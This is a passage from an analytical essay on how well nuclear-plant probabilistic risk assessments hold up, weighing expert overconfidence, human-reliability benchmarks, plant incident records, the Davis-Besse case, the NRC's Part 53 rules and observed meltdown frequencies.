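The shortfall may have more innocent explanations. People might trust a researcher's diagram to list the main causes, or they might be unsure whether a dead ignition coil counts as one of the "other engine problems". *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, a 1994 paper by Kolzow and Edward Russo, tested both ideas against the simplest one, that people underrate causes that do not come to mind. The experiment varied how believable the cover story was and separated thinking up causes from sorting them into branches. The shortfall appeared again. Causes that did not come to mind were a broad threat to such estimates, and unclear categories sometimes added to the error.

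A reactor fault tree has no branch for "all other problems," so the experiment bears mainly on later judgments that a finished set of trees is complete enough. Rasmussen's team and some of Lewis's reviewers made such judgments. Unlike the students, they were specialists, but the mechanics also knew their subject and still assigned the missing branches about half the probability they should have. This is a good reason to discount expert assurances of completeness, although a test with cars cannot show by how much.

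### Ranges that miss the answer

In *Knowing with Certainty* (1977), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people questions with two possible answers and had them state the odds that they had picked the right one. When people gave odds of a million to one, they were wrong more than one time in twenty.

These were lay people answering general questions, so a nuclear engineer might reasonably doubt that the result applied to specialists. In 1976 the engineers Hynes and Vanmarcke reported a more relevant test, in which they asked seven well-known soil engineers to predict how high builders could raise an embankment on soft clay before the ground gave way. Each engineer also gave a range that he thought had an even chance of containing the answer. The embankment failed at a height outside all seven ranges.

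If the ranges had been the right width and the engineers' errors independent, this would happen once in 128 times. The errors were probably not independent, because the engineers had learned the same theories and were all looking at the same clay. The result is therefore weaker evidence of overconfidence than it looks, but it also shows that several experts can all be wrong for the same reason, just as a common cause can disable several safety systems at once.

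### Turning a mistake into a number

Human error is the part of a PRA that relies most heavily on judgment. Lewis's reviewers had noted that the 1975 team's data on it were weak. Analysts now use human reliability analysis, a family of methods for assigning probabilities to mistakes by operators and maintenance staff. In one of the oldest, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), analysts break a task into small steps and look up an error rate for each in a handbook. SPAR-H, a shorter method that the Idaho National Laboratory developed for the NRC, is easier to follow by hand.

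The SPAR-H analyst first splits the task into diagnosis, or working out what is wrong, and action, or doing something about it. Diagnosis starts with an error probability of one in 100 and action with one in 1,000. The analyst then rates eight conditions, known as performance-shaping factors:

- available time
- stress
- complexity
- experience and training
- procedures
- instruments and controls
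- fitness for duty
- the way the crew works together

Each rating has a fixed multiplier. High stress, for example, doubles the error probability.

A steam generator is a large heat exchanger in which hot reactor water boils a separate supply of water. If one of its tubes bursts, radioactive water leaks into the steam, and the crew has to find out which generator is leaking and close it off. In a hypothetical case where the radiation alarms that would normally identify it have failed, the analyst rates stress as high (a factor of 2) and the diagnosis as moderately complex (another factor of 2), so the combined factor F is 4 before the analyst considers the instruments.

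When three or more conditions are unfavorable, simple multiplication can produce a probability greater than one. The method therefore has a correction, P = N × F / (N × (F − 1) + 1), in which N is the starting probability. The result depends heavily on how the analyst rates the instruments:

| Rating of the instruments | Multiplier | Combined factor F | Chance of a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
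| Adequate | 1 | 4 | 0.04 |
| Poor | 10 | 40 | 0.29 |
| Missing or misleading | 50 | 200 | 0.67 |

The same stress and complexity raise the chance of an error in the action from 0.001 to 0.004, and the analyst adds this to the diagnosis figure. Another analyst who assumes that the written procedures will lead the crew to the right generator may leave out diagnosis and report only the 0.004, which is about 170 times lower than the highest estimate for the same crew and accident.

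A reviewer can easily check the arithmetic, but it is harder to check why the analyst called the instruments "poor" instead of "misleading" unless the analyst wrote down a reason.

### Fifteen teams at Ispra

In the 1980s, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre at Ispra in Italy tested how much such choices matter by giving several teams the same problem. *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991) describes four of these exercises, which covered the reliability of a safety system, common-cause failures, human error and whole accident sequences.

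*Survey of methods used to assess human reliability in the human factors reliability benchmark exercise* (Poucet, 1988) describes an exercise on human error involving fifteen teams from manufacturers, utilities, licensing bodies and research institutes in eleven countries. One problem concerned routine testing and maintenance, in which workers might disable equipment or fail to notice a fault, and the other concerned operators who had to diagnose and correct a malfunction. The teams' estimates for the same actions differed widely.

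Repeat analyses of the same plant can show that some teams must be wrong, but not which team is closest to the truth. *Lessons Learned on Benchmarking from the International Human Reliability Analysis Empirical Study* notes that the earlier benchmarks compared methods with one another. Agreement between teams would also have been weak evidence of accuracy, because teams that take their error rates from the same handbook can agree on a wrong answer.

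### Fourteen crews at Halden

The first large test against real operators used a full-scale control room simulator at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. Organizations from ten countries took part, and *The International HRA Empirical Study* (NRC, 2014) summarizes the results. Fourteen licensed crews from the same plant worked through four simulated accidents. These were a plain and a harder version of a burst steam generator tube, and a plain and a harder version of a loss of feedwater, the water that the steam generators boil.

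Thirteen teams of analysts produced 14 sets of predictions for 15 tasks. The analysts did not see the crews' results, and the people who scored the crews did not see the predictions, until both were complete.

In the harder tube accident, which had the same failed radiation alarms as the example above, seven of the 14 crews failed to identify and isolate the leaking generator. In the harder feedwater accident, the level readings were wrong on two of the three steam generators. Crews were supposed to notice the falling levels and start "bleed and feed", an emergency measure in which operators let hot water out of the reactor and pump cold water in. Seven of the ten crews whose runs the organizers could analyze did not start it before the generators ran dry. Many had the correct trends on a screen but were absorbed in the procedure for restoring feedwater.

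Even after the organizers dropped the highest and lowest estimate for each task, the predictions for the tube accidents typically differed by a factor of about 100, and those for the feedwater accidents by a factor of ten or a little more. No method was consistently cautious, and some gave one of the highest estimates for one task and one of the lowest for another. The NRC warned regulators against assuming that a simple method will always give a safely high number.

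Many teams also underestimated how often crews would fail the hardest tasks. One team assumed, as in the last case of the worked example, that the crew would diagnose the accident correctly once it began following the procedures, which made its estimates for the tube accidents less accurate. This supports the charge that risk analysts expect too much of operators, at least when instruments mislead the operators. But most predicted failure probabilities for the hardest feedwater task were above one in ten, so the teams did expect crews to have serious trouble with it.

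The errors ran the other way in estimates of a second failure after a first. Many analysts use a THERP rule that raises the probability of the second failure. If that probability is P when the task is considered alone, the rule raises it to (1 + 6P)/7 for moderate dependence and (1 + P)/2 for high dependence. When P is 1 percent, the results are 15 percent and just over 50 percent. All seven crews that missed the first deadline for bleed and feed still started it before the core would have been damaged. Seven recoveries in a row would happen only once in 128 times if the true chance of a second failure were 50 percent, but about one time in three if it were 15 percent. The result is therefore evidence against the high-dependence formula but does little to test the moderate one. The analysts had not allowed for the new information that reached the crews as the accident went on.

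The experiment was much less informative about easy tasks. The NRC calculated that when none of 14 crews fails, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere between one in 10,000 and 13 percent, a range that includes almost any prediction. If crews really fail a task once in 1,000 times, only about one in 70 experiments with 14 crews will include a failure. Simulator experiments can therefore show that an estimate for a hard task is badly optimistic, but they cannot confirm the small probabilities that a PRA assigns to routine ones.

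The crews also differed more than analysts expected, even though they came from one plant and used the same emergency procedures. Crews that shared information well, or were more willing to act on what they knew, did better. Most methods assume a typical crew, and an analyst working on a real plant seldom sees enough crews to estimate such differences.

### What practitioners changed

One answer to doubts about expert judgment is expert elicitation, a structured procedure for turning specialists' judgments into probabilities. *SLIM-MAUD* (Embrey, Humphreys and colleagues, 1984), developed under an NRC contract, is a version for human error. Specialists judge how much each condition affects performance and score the task on each one, which gives the task an overall index. Analysts then convert the index into a probability using two tasks whose error rates they already know. If a task scoring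 20 goes wrong once in ten times and one scoring 80 goes wrong once in 1,000, a task scoring 50 goes wrong once in 100. The accuracy of the method depends on those two reference rates and on the assumption that a straight line on a logarithmic scale connects them.

The NRC used elicitation much more widely in NUREG-1150, its five-plant update of the 1975 risk study. For questions that neither data nor computer models could settle, such as how a containment would behave in a severe accident, it convened panels of specialists. The panelists were trained to state probabilities, exchanged analyses and gave their estimates separately. The analysts averaged these estimates with equal weights. In *Final Reports of the NUREG-1150 Review Committees*, Taylor (1990) told the NRC's commissioners that both outside committees recommended publishing the study as soon as possible. Herbert Kouts, who had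 served in Lewis's group, chaired one of the committees, and Rasmussen was a member, so the reviewers already believed in the method.

Averaging preserves the specialists' disagreement in the uncertainty band, where readers can see it, which partly answers the charge of false certainty. It does not correct a mistake that all the specialists share. As a partial remedy, Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, proposed also asking each expert questions whose answers the analysts know but the expert does not, and giving more weight to experts whose ranges contain the right answers about as often as they should. In panels that have used his procedure, many experts' ranges have been too narrow, much like those of the soil engineers. Experts who do well on the test questions may still misjudge an accident that has never happened.

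Other practitioners changed how they look for crew mistakes. The NRC's method ATHEANA and the French utility EDF's method MERMOS have the analyst search for situations that would mislead a competent crew, such as a failed gauge that makes the wrong action look right, and write out how the accident would unfold. The Halden results partly support this approach. The stories often matched what crews later did, and plant staff could use them to fix a confusing display or procedure. But better stories did not reliably produce better probabilities, because the methods gave analysts no firm way to turn a story into a number. The NRC added that two teams that agreed on the story might still assign different probabilities.

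Peer review is another standard answer. Outside reviewers cannot recheck every error probability in a plant study, so they mostly check whether the numbers are consistent with one another, with harder tasks getting higher values. Several sets of predictions at Halden would have failed this check, because the analysts had described one task as much harder than another and then given the two nearly the same probability. It would be harder for reviewers to notice that a whole set was too low, since they compare the estimates only with each other.

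### A second test, with teams sharing a method

At Halden nearly every team had used a different method, so nobody could tell whether the methods or the people caused the disagreement. A follow-up study at an American plant's training simulator assigned most methods to at least two teams each. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester et al., 2014) reports that nine teams predicted how four crews of five operators would handle three accidents. This time the analysts could visit the plant, watch a crew in training and interview the instructors, as they would for a real PRA.

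All four crews failed the hardest task, which followed the loss of the water that cools and seals the main coolant pumps. Three of four failed the next hardest, and none failed the other two tasks for which the researchers had data. Most teams ranked the tasks in roughly the right order, but many again underestimated the hardest.

The spread was narrower than in the Halden study. For most tasks, teams using the same method came within about a factor of ten of each other, and the different methods also agreed more closely. SPAR-H gave less consistent results than the others. The study cannot show what narrowed the spread, because several things changed at once. The analysts visited the plant, some had taken part in the Halden study, and most knew its results. They were also predicting the behavior of American crews, which some of them had found easier than predicting that of European crews.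 With four crews, the study gives only a rough idea of how accurate the predictions were.

The teams disagreed most about the easiest task, a burst tube with no complications. They all ranked it easiest, but a couple of their error estimates were far lower than the rest, which suggests that specialists do not agree on how often a trained crew errs in good conditions. This matters because many human actions in a PRA are simple, and because a test with a few crews cannot establish the error rate.

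*The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) compared the reasoning behind the teams' estimates and found several cases in which even teams with similar probabilities expected the crew to fail for different reasons. One team might put most of the risk in the diagnosis and another in carrying out the steps, so a plant that wanted to reduce the risk might retrain its operators on one team's advice and rewrite a procedure on the other's. Teams that interviewed the same instructors also came away with different impressions.

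## Plant operating records compared with plant risk studies

Simulator tests last a few hours and involve a few crews, whereas American reactors have run for decades. Their owners must report safety violations, design errors and equipment failures to the NRC, and by the late 1990s critics could compare those reports with the plants' own risk studies.

In 1988 the NRC ordered every owner to look for ways its plant might suffer a severe accident. All the owners chose to do PRAs, which they submitted in the early 1990s. In *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, UCS's nuclear safety engineer, David Lochbaum (2000), identified six of the analysts' assumptions and argued that the plants' records contradicted all of them.

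| What the analysts assumed | What the records showed |
|---|---|
| Plants meet all their safety requirements | Owners reported between 1,178 and 2,895 violations a year from 1987 to 1997 |
| Design and construction are sound | Owners reported 3,540 design errors from 1985 through 1994, almost one a day |
| Equipment does not age | A pipe at Surry, in Virginia, wore thin until it burst in 1986 and killed four workers |
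| The reactor vessel cannot break | Yankee Rowe, in Massachusetts, closed in 1992 because its vessel had become brittle |
| Workers make few serious mistakes | People contributed over 90 percent of the added risk in 20 recent incidents |
| Only damage to the core matters | Brookhaven researchers estimated that an accident in a pool of spent fuel could kill tens of thousands |

The violation counts are weak evidence on their own, because a violation can be anything from a late test to a disabled pump. But nine reactors were shut down for all of 1997 while their owners repaired safety equipment. The risk studies those owners had already submitted to the NRC assumed that the equipment met its requirements.

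Most analysts assume that a part fails at a constant rate. Real parts tend to fail more often when they are new and again when they are old, so a graph of the failure rate over time is shaped like a bathtub, and the constant rate matches only the flat bottom. The NRC's own instructors taught this to agency managers in December 1998. The assumption does little harm as long as owners replace parts before they wear out, but the pipe at Surry was not replaced in time.

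Analysts left out a break in the reactor vessel, the steel pot that holds the core, and Lochbaum thought they had no choice. Water would pour out faster than all the emergency pumps could replace it, so every such break would melt the core. Yankee Rowe's owner closed the plant before any break occurred. The case shows that vessels weaken, but not how often one would fail.

The best example involving human error came from the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, where Lochbaum had been one of two engineers who questioned the safety of the spent fuel pool. The NRC's analysts assumed workers would start to restore cooling as soon as the pool reached 125 degrees Fahrenheit. The engineers pointed out that the workers had no instrument to measure the pool's temperature. The NRC kept the assumption, which by Lochbaum's estimate made the accident look 10 to 100 times less likely.

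He concluded that all six assumptions made accidents look too rare. That follows for each assumption on its own, but he looked only for errors in that direction. Analysts also make cautious assumptions, as Lewis's reviewers had found, so a list of optimistic errors cannot establish that the total estimated accident frequency is too low.

### Whether probability can handle a blunder

In January 1999 Lochbaum told the NRC's commissioners that nobody fed design failures back into the risk studies. The chair, Shirley Ann Jackson, asked the agency's research director, Ashok Thadani, whether this was true. Thadani said it was and called it a recognized weakness, but he also defended the omission. He said that a design failure was "a blunder in my view", not a random event, and that "at a plant there is or is not a design problem."

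Thadani was right that a flaw is either present or absent, but the analyst usually does not know which. If one plant in 100 has a hidden flaw that disables a backup system, the system at a plant picked at random has at least a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed, however reliable its pumps are. This is an ordinary use of probability, and the reported errors are evidence of how common such flaws are.

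The reports are hard to turn into a rate. Owners fix most of the flaws they find, and many would never have disabled anything, so 3,540 reports are weak evidence of how many serious flaws remain. Risk studies also help to find flaws. The NRC wrote in 1984 that almost every plant-specific PRA had revealed a deficiency in the plant's design or operation.

The backup shutdown system on boiling-water reactors gives some idea of how large the effect could be. If the control rods do not go in, operators can pump in a liquid that absorbs neutrons and stops the chain reaction. Susquehanna's owner calculated that this system would fail once in 16,666 demands. The United States had 35 boiling-water reactors, and their crews tested the system every one to three months. Lochbaum worked out that, at that rate, one test should fail nationwide every 40 to 119 years. He found three reports of disabled systems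 in 20 months. Both pumps were inoperable at FitzPatrick, in New York, in 1996 and at Susquehanna in a case reported in January 1998. At Big Rock Point, in Michigan, workers dismantling the plant found a severed pipe that had disabled the system for 13 to 18 years.

Owners must call equipment inoperable if it falls short of its specification, even if it would still work, so the two pump cases are not conclusive. The severed pipe is more serious. Even if all 35 reactors had run for 30 years each, 13 years without a working system would be one-eightieth of the total operating time, about 200 times Susquehanna's figure. The chance of a core melt would rise by far less, because operators need the system only when the control rods have already failed.

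### What twin plants prove

The NRC wrote in 1998 that it had neither developed a PRA standard nor endorsed one from the industry. Plant owners defined core damage differently, some by the water level in the vessel and others by the temperature of the fuel. To test the consequences, Lochbaum compared Westinghouse plants of the same or similar design.

| Plants | Owners | Difference in the calculated results |
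|---|---|---|
| Callaway (Missouri) and Wolf Creek (Kansas) | Different | 10-fold for a flood in the same electrical room, 20-fold for a small pipe break |
| Indian Point 2 and 3 (New York) | Different | 27 percent in total core damage frequency |
| Sequoyah and Watts Bar (Tennessee) | Same | About 9-fold in total core damage frequency, later 2-fold |

The Indian Point comparison is very weak evidence because a difference of 27 percent is trivial when either figure is uncertain by a factor of several. Indian Point 3's owner also explained that the two teams had divided the work differently between event trees and fault trees.

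Callaway and Wolf Creek were built from the same blueprints, so the tenfold and twentyfold gaps between their risk estimates look much worse than they would for plants of different designs. Some of the difference could be real, since each owner trains its own crews and writes its own procedures, but more of it could be chance. If both teams' figures were uncertain by a factor of five either way, as Rasmussen's team claimed for its own results, and their errors were independent, their estimates for the same accident would differ by more than a factor of ten about one time in ten. An analyst who compares dozens of accidents at two plants should expect several gaps of this size.

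This defense weakens the case for using PRAs to rank accidents, a use the NRC continued to allow after 1979. The flood in the electrical room ranked as the most likely cause of core damage at Callaway, while the small pipe break ranked fifth there and eighteenth at Wolf Creek. If a different team can change an accident's rank that much, an owner who follows the ranking may spend money in the wrong place.

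The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) ran both Sequoyah and Watts Bar, so differences between owners cannot explain the gap between the two plants' risk estimates. Lochbaum describes the gap as 13-fold in his summary and nearly tenfold in the body. The frequencies he cites, one in 3,030 years for Watts Bar and one in 26,525 for Sequoyah, differ by a factor of about nine. TVA then recalculated Watts Bar's frequency as one in 12,500 years, below the NRC's benchmark of one in 10,000. Lochbaum accused TVA of adjusting the inputs until the plant passed.

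He did not show that any particular change was wrong, and a first estimate often contains crude, cautious assumptions that better analysis removes. But the procedure is still biased, even if TVA made every correction honestly. An owner has much more reason to re-examine a result that fails a benchmark than one that passes, so errors that make a plant look dangerous are more likely to be corrected than errors that make it look safe.

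### People in the risk studies and in real incidents

Lochbaum's 90 percent figure for human error comes from a February 2000 report by the Idaho National Engineering and Environmental Laboratory. The laboratory's analysts examined 20 recent incidents at American plants and found that people contributed over 90 percent of "event importance" on average. They wrote that human performance accounted for only 5 to 8 percent of risk in the plant risk studies. The two percentages measure different things, so the contrast does not show that the studies underrated human error by a factor of more than ten.

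Event importance starts from an incident that has happened. The analyst enters the failures that occurred into a computer model of the plant and calculates the chance that the core would have been damaged. Subtracting the plant's normal chance of core damage over the same period gives the importance of the event. The human share is the part of that increase that comes from failures people caused:

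Human share = (chance of core damage with the human-caused failures − normal chance) ÷ (chance with all the failures − normal chance)

Suppose a plant's normal chance of core damage over some period is 1 in 100,000, and an incident raises it to 21 in 100,000. If the human-caused failures alone would have raised it to 19 in 100,000, the human share of the increase is 18 out of 20, or 90 percent. The human share in a plant risk study covers every accident the analysts imagined, most of which have never happened, and includes only the human errors they listed separately. If a pump fails because a mechanic repaired it badly, the failure is part of the pump's ordinary failure rate in the risk study, but the Idaho analysts counted it as human-caused. The same plant can therefore have a human share of 6 percent in its risk study and 90 percent in its incidents without contradiction.

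How the Idaho analysts chose and scored incidents also pushed their figure up, as they acknowledged in the larger version of the work, NRC's *Review of Findings for Human Performance Contribution to Risk in Operating Events* (2002). They started with 48 incidents and dropped 11 that involved no human contribution. In the rest, they counted a component's failure as entirely human if it was influenced by any one of poor maintenance, operation, procedures, knowledge or response to earlier warnings. Nineteen of the 23 incidents they could quantify scored 100 percent for human contribution.

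The analysts gave the average human contribution as 62 percent, not 90. The scores for the 23 incidents average about 92 percent. Counting the 11 excluded incidents as zero lowers the average to 62 percent, which is probably how the analysts got their figure. With either average, nobody can work out from this sample how much of a reactor's total risk is due to people. The analysts also left out people's positive contribution, although operating crews had brought every incident to a safe end.

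The analysts counted 270 errors in 37 incidents. Four out of five were latent, meaning that someone had made them before the incident and nobody had noticed. Design errors were present in 81 percent of the incidents and maintenance errors in 76 percent. In 41 percent, the plant had failed to act on known problems or warnings. The simulator experiments had tested how crews respond once an accident has begun, but errors in that response were a minority in the real incidents.

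The worst of the 23 incidents occurred in January 1996 at Wolf Creek, which had appeared safer than its twin plant in the risk studies. Ice formed on the plant's cooling-water intake screens. Engineers had designed the warming line badly and had not checked their assumptions about when such ice would form, so the operators did not recognize the conditions when they occurred. Given the failures that occurred, the analysts estimated the chance of core damage at about one in 190.

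If latent errors are already part of equipment failure rates, as the NRC analysts mostly believed, then listing them separately would change the explanation of the risk but not its size. This is a good answer to the contrast between 90 and 5 percent, but it works less well for common-cause failures, which a single machine's failure rate cannot represent. At the Robinson plant in South Carolina in 1992, two errors in keeping pipes clean disabled two of the three pumps that inject emergency water and left it uncertain whether the third would work.

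### Standards and precursors

Lochbaum asked the NRC to set a minimum standard for risk studies and to stop relaxing rules based on them until plant owners met it. The agency had, for example, just let Iowa's Duane Arnold plant test some valves every ten years instead of every two. He largely got the standard he asked for. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a PRA standard in 2002, and the NRC endorsed it, with reservations, in Regulatory Guide 1.200, first issued for trial use in 2004 and revised several times since. The standard lists what a PRA must contain and requires review by outside analysts. Owners who want the NRC to rely on their results use the guide to show that the PRA is good enough for the decision at hand.

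Common rules should narrow gaps like the one between the Indian Point studies, which used different methods. They do much less about flaws that nobody has found. The NRC conceded in its 1998 guidance that the effect of whatever an analysis leaves out is difficult, if not impossible, to estimate.

Another answer to the critics is the Accident Sequence Precursor program, which supplied most of the Idaho incidents. NRC analysts search the plants' reports for incidents that brought a reactor closer to core damage and calculate how close it came. Analysts also use operating experience to update the models' failure rates for parts and the frequency of faults such as power losses. The program thus does what Lochbaum asked for, though it has the gap for design errors that Thadani admitted.

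The program depends on the models that it is supposed to check. Fourteen of the 37 incidents in the NRC review got no number at all, because they happened under conditions, such as shutdown, that the models did not cover. The results also moved a great deal when the models changed. For some incidents, the chance of core damage came out like this:

| Incident | Earlier precursor analysis | Idaho reanalysis |
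|---|---|---|
| Wolf Creek, 1996 | 2 in 10,000 | 5 in 1,000 |
| Perry (Ohio), 1993 | 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 1,000 |
| Limerick 1 (Pennsylvania), 1995 | 1 in 100,000 | 5 in 10,000 |
| Arkansas Nuclear One, Unit 1, 1996 | 6 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

These estimates changed by factors of about 17 to 60, and not all in the same direction. The Idaho analysts attributed the differences to better models and data, which may be right. But the analysts in both columns already knew what had failed, whereas a plant risk study has to predict what will fail.

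### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid in the cooling water had leaked through cracked tubes and eaten through the lid's six inches of carbon steel, down to a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick that was not designed to hold pressure. The lining had bulged and showed signs of cracking. If it had given way, the reactor would have lost its cooling water, and if the backup systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted.

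The plant was running that winter only because the NRC had let it delay an inspection that required a shutdown. After cracks turned up in the tubes that pass through another plant's vessel lid, the agency asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect theirs by the end of 2001 or explain why they could wait. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until the plant refueled at the end of March, and the two sides settled on mid-February. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the decision in *Nuclear Regulation* (2004).

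The NRC staff had good reason to worry about Davis-Besse. All six other reactors from its manufacturer had cracked tubes and leaks, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably did too. In September 2001 the staff judged that the plant met only one of the five safety principles in the agency's guidance. They drafted an order to shut it down, but the agency decided it needed direct proof of a leak, which it could get only by shutting the plant down.

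The risk estimate had two parts. The NRC took the chance that a cracked tube would shoot out of the lid as one in 50 per year, partly from information that FirstEnergy had supplied. FirstEnergy also supplied the chance that the resulting leak would end in core damage, about one in 370. Multiplying the two gives 5.4 in 100,000 per year. For the seven extra weeks of operation, the NRC arrived at about five in a million. (Seven weeks is 13 percent of a year, which would give seven in a million, so the agency either rounded down or used a shorter period.)

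GAO compared the yearly figure with the NRC's guidelines and called it too high. NRC (2004) replied that the yearly figure was only a step in the calculation, since nobody had considered letting the plant run for another year, and that five in a million was acceptable. Multiplying by time is correct for measuring the risk the delay added. But a yearly limit is weak if owners can average over the months when a plant is shut down or repaired, because a reactor could then run at ten times the limit for five weeks and still pass.

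More seriously, neither figure included corrosion. GAO's consultants, three professors of nuclear engineering, said the NRC should have expected it because French plants had dealt with such corrosion during the 1990s. An internal NRC memo had raised the possibility in 1994, though it concluded that the acid would need at least six to nine years to threaten the lid. The consultants also criticized the staff for not calculating any uncertainty. They thought a realistic uncertainty range would probably have been too wide for the estimate to be useful.

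The NRC answered that every risk assessment assumes "complete and accurate information from the licensee", and that FirstEnergy had given it an inaccurate picture of the lid. It said that boron leaking onto a clean lid leaves dry crystals that do no damage, and that the staff believed workers had cleaned this one. This answer shifts much of the blame to the owner, but it also concedes Lochbaum's point that risk studies assume plants always meet their requirements. The agency had calculated the reactor's risk from the owner's inaccurate description of its condition.

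The agency pointed out that an inspection in December would have found the same hole. The corrosion had gone on for years, so the delay did not cause it, but the delay kept the reactor running for seven more weeks with only a thin steel lining left at the hole. The case also does not show that traditional rules would have worked better than a risk calculation. The required inspections could be done without removing the insulation over the lid, and the leak was about one-fortieth of the limit on unexplained leakage.

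It is also unclear how much the number influenced the decision. Some NRC officials told GAO that it was part of the basis, while the agency said its experts on cracking had relied more on how much sound metal should have remained in the tubes. FirstEnergy had offered several safety measures in return for the delay, including a slightly lower operating temperature, but one NRC official dismissed them as "window dressing". The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had largely wanted to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown, which the agency denied. GAO could not settle the question because the NRC had kept no record of the meeting where it made the decision and had waited a year to send FirstEnergy its reasons. GAO recommended specific guidance on when to shut a plant down, but the NRC refused, saying its existing rules were enough in the vast majority of cases.

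After the damage came to light, the NRC reassessed its risk. According to Resilience's *$600M Damage to Ohio Nuclear Reactor*, the agency rated the damage about as serious as two of the worst incidents of the previous decade, an accidental draining of reactor water at Wolf Creek in 1994 and a loss of outside power at the Catawba plant in South Carolina in 1996. The NRC added that the containment and other systems would have protected the public even if the core had been damaged.

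### The new American reactor rules

The dispute now concerns reactors that nobody has yet built. According to Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026), the NRC had looked since the mid-2000s for ways to make calculated risk central to licensing, but its rules still consisted mainly of detailed requirements for water-cooled reactors. In a 2019 law, Congress told the agency to write more flexible rules. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to revise its regulations wholesale, with final rules due by November 2026, and to decide on license applications within 18 months.

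The most important result so far is Part 53, an optional set of licensing rules for any type of reactor, which the commissioners approved on March 26, 2026. Applicants can still use the older rules (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors*, 2026). Under Part 53, designers may use risk analyses to work out which safety and security requirements their plant needs. Nuclear Engineering International (2026) reported that the NRC hoped to cut reviews to 18 months or less and perhaps halve the cost of applying. Lawyers at Beveridge & Diamond, in *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026), advised developers to start their PRAs early, because a late one could use up the time the rule is meant to save.

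The NRC also dropped a requirement that does not depend on calculated risk. The proposed Part 53 would have required operators to run a program for keeping the public's radiation doses from plant discharges as low as reasonably achievable. According to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), the final rule requires only a program to control and monitor the discharges. The agency said its general radiation rules already covered the matter.

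In the American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, NRC chairman Ho Nieh defended the change, saying that the old rules came from a time when engineers knew less about reactors and had cruder tools for judging their safety, and that the agency was "removing the friction in legacy frameworks". This argument is reasonable for designs that the old rules never fitted, such as low-pressure reactors, for which requirements about high-pressure pipe breaks are barely relevant.

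UCS has objected mainly on other grounds. Edwin Lyman, who directs its work on nuclear power safety, responded to the 2025 order by warning that a serious accident was virtually certain without an independent NRC. This is a political claim that no risk calculation can confirm or refute. An earlier complaint of his bears more directly on the risk estimates. In 2021 he urged the government to suspend its program for demonstrating new reactor types until the NRC had decided whether developers must first test full-scale prototypes.

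Operating experience partly supports this second argument. Analysts in the 1990s had thousands of reactor-years of records from water-cooled plants, yet owners were still reporting design errors almost daily, some of them decades old. Developers of reactors cooled by molten salt or liquid sodium have records from only a few reactors, most of them small or experimental. They will have to take many of their failure rates from other industries or from expert judgment, and it will be years before there are enough incident reports to test those rates.

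## Counts of meltdowns compared with calculated frequencies

Lochbaum used reports of faults that might have led to a meltdown. Reactors have also run long enough for critics to estimate the frequency of meltdowns by dividing the number of cores that have melted by the total years of reactor operation. This method needs no fault trees or expert opinion, but the result depends on a few accidents.

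### A frequency from three accidents

Three accidents at commercial power plants have melted a large part of a reactor core: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. By March 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. This works out to one accident per 4,800 reactor-years, about four times the core-melt frequency calculated in the Reactor Safety Study.

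Three accidents is a small count, and chance could easily have made it one or six. Statisticians usually model rare, unrelated events with the Poisson formula. If accidents happen at a steady rate f per reactor-year, the chance of exactly n accidents in T reactor-years is e^(−fT) × (fT)^n / n!. At the lowest plausible rate, three or more accidents would happen only 2.5 percent of the time, which requires fT = 0.62. At the highest, three or fewer would happen only 2.5 percent of the time, which requires fT = 8.77. With T = 14,500, the 95 percent range for f is one accident per 23,000 reactor-years to one per 1,700.

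A count that stops on the day of an accident makes the rate look high, because it includes the accident but none of the accident-free years that follow. No power reactor has melted down since 2011. About 440 reactors were running then, and the number has stayed near or above 400, so the cumulative total had reached roughly 21,000 reactor-years by late 2026. Three accidents over that total is a rate of one per 7,000 reactor-years, with a range from one per 34,000 to one per 2,400.

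The answer also depends on what one counts:

| What one counts | Number | Rate to March 2011 | 95% range, if all were independent | Rate to late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three accidents | 3 | 1 in 4,800 | 1 in 23,000 to 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 7,000 |
| The cores that melted in them (three at Fukushima) | 5 | 1 in 2,900 | 1 in 8,900 to 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 4,200 |
| Smaller and earlier melts as well | 11 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,600 to 1 in 700 | 1 in 1,900 |

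The count of 11 comes from *General Conclusions*, the closing chapter of a book on nuclear accidents, which compares it with risk assessments that give between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. Bizet and Lévêque (2016), in *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents*, used a much lower figure for the assessments, one in a million per reactor per year. They pointed out that with 400 reactors this means a major accident every 2,500 years, whereas the rate of one in 10,000 that they drew from past accidents means one every 25 years.

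How badly the assessments fail therefore depends on which one is tested. The next table gives, for each calculated rate, the chance of three or more accidents if that rate were correct for all the world's reactors.

| Calculated rate per reactor-year | Chance of three or more by March 2011 | Chance of three or more by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 18% | 35% |
| 1 in 20,000 (Reactor Safety Study) | 4% | 9% |
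| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2,200 | 1 in 760 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 660,000 |

The 1975 estimate was probably too low, but the observed rate is below the study's upper bound of three in 10,000, so the accidents do not refute the study if its uncertainty band is taken into account. They also do not refute the Tennessee Valley Authority's figures for Watts Bar and Sequoyah, which lie on either side of the 1975 estimate. However, the accidents are strong evidence against any claim that the world's existing reactors melted down at most once in 100,000 reactor-years.

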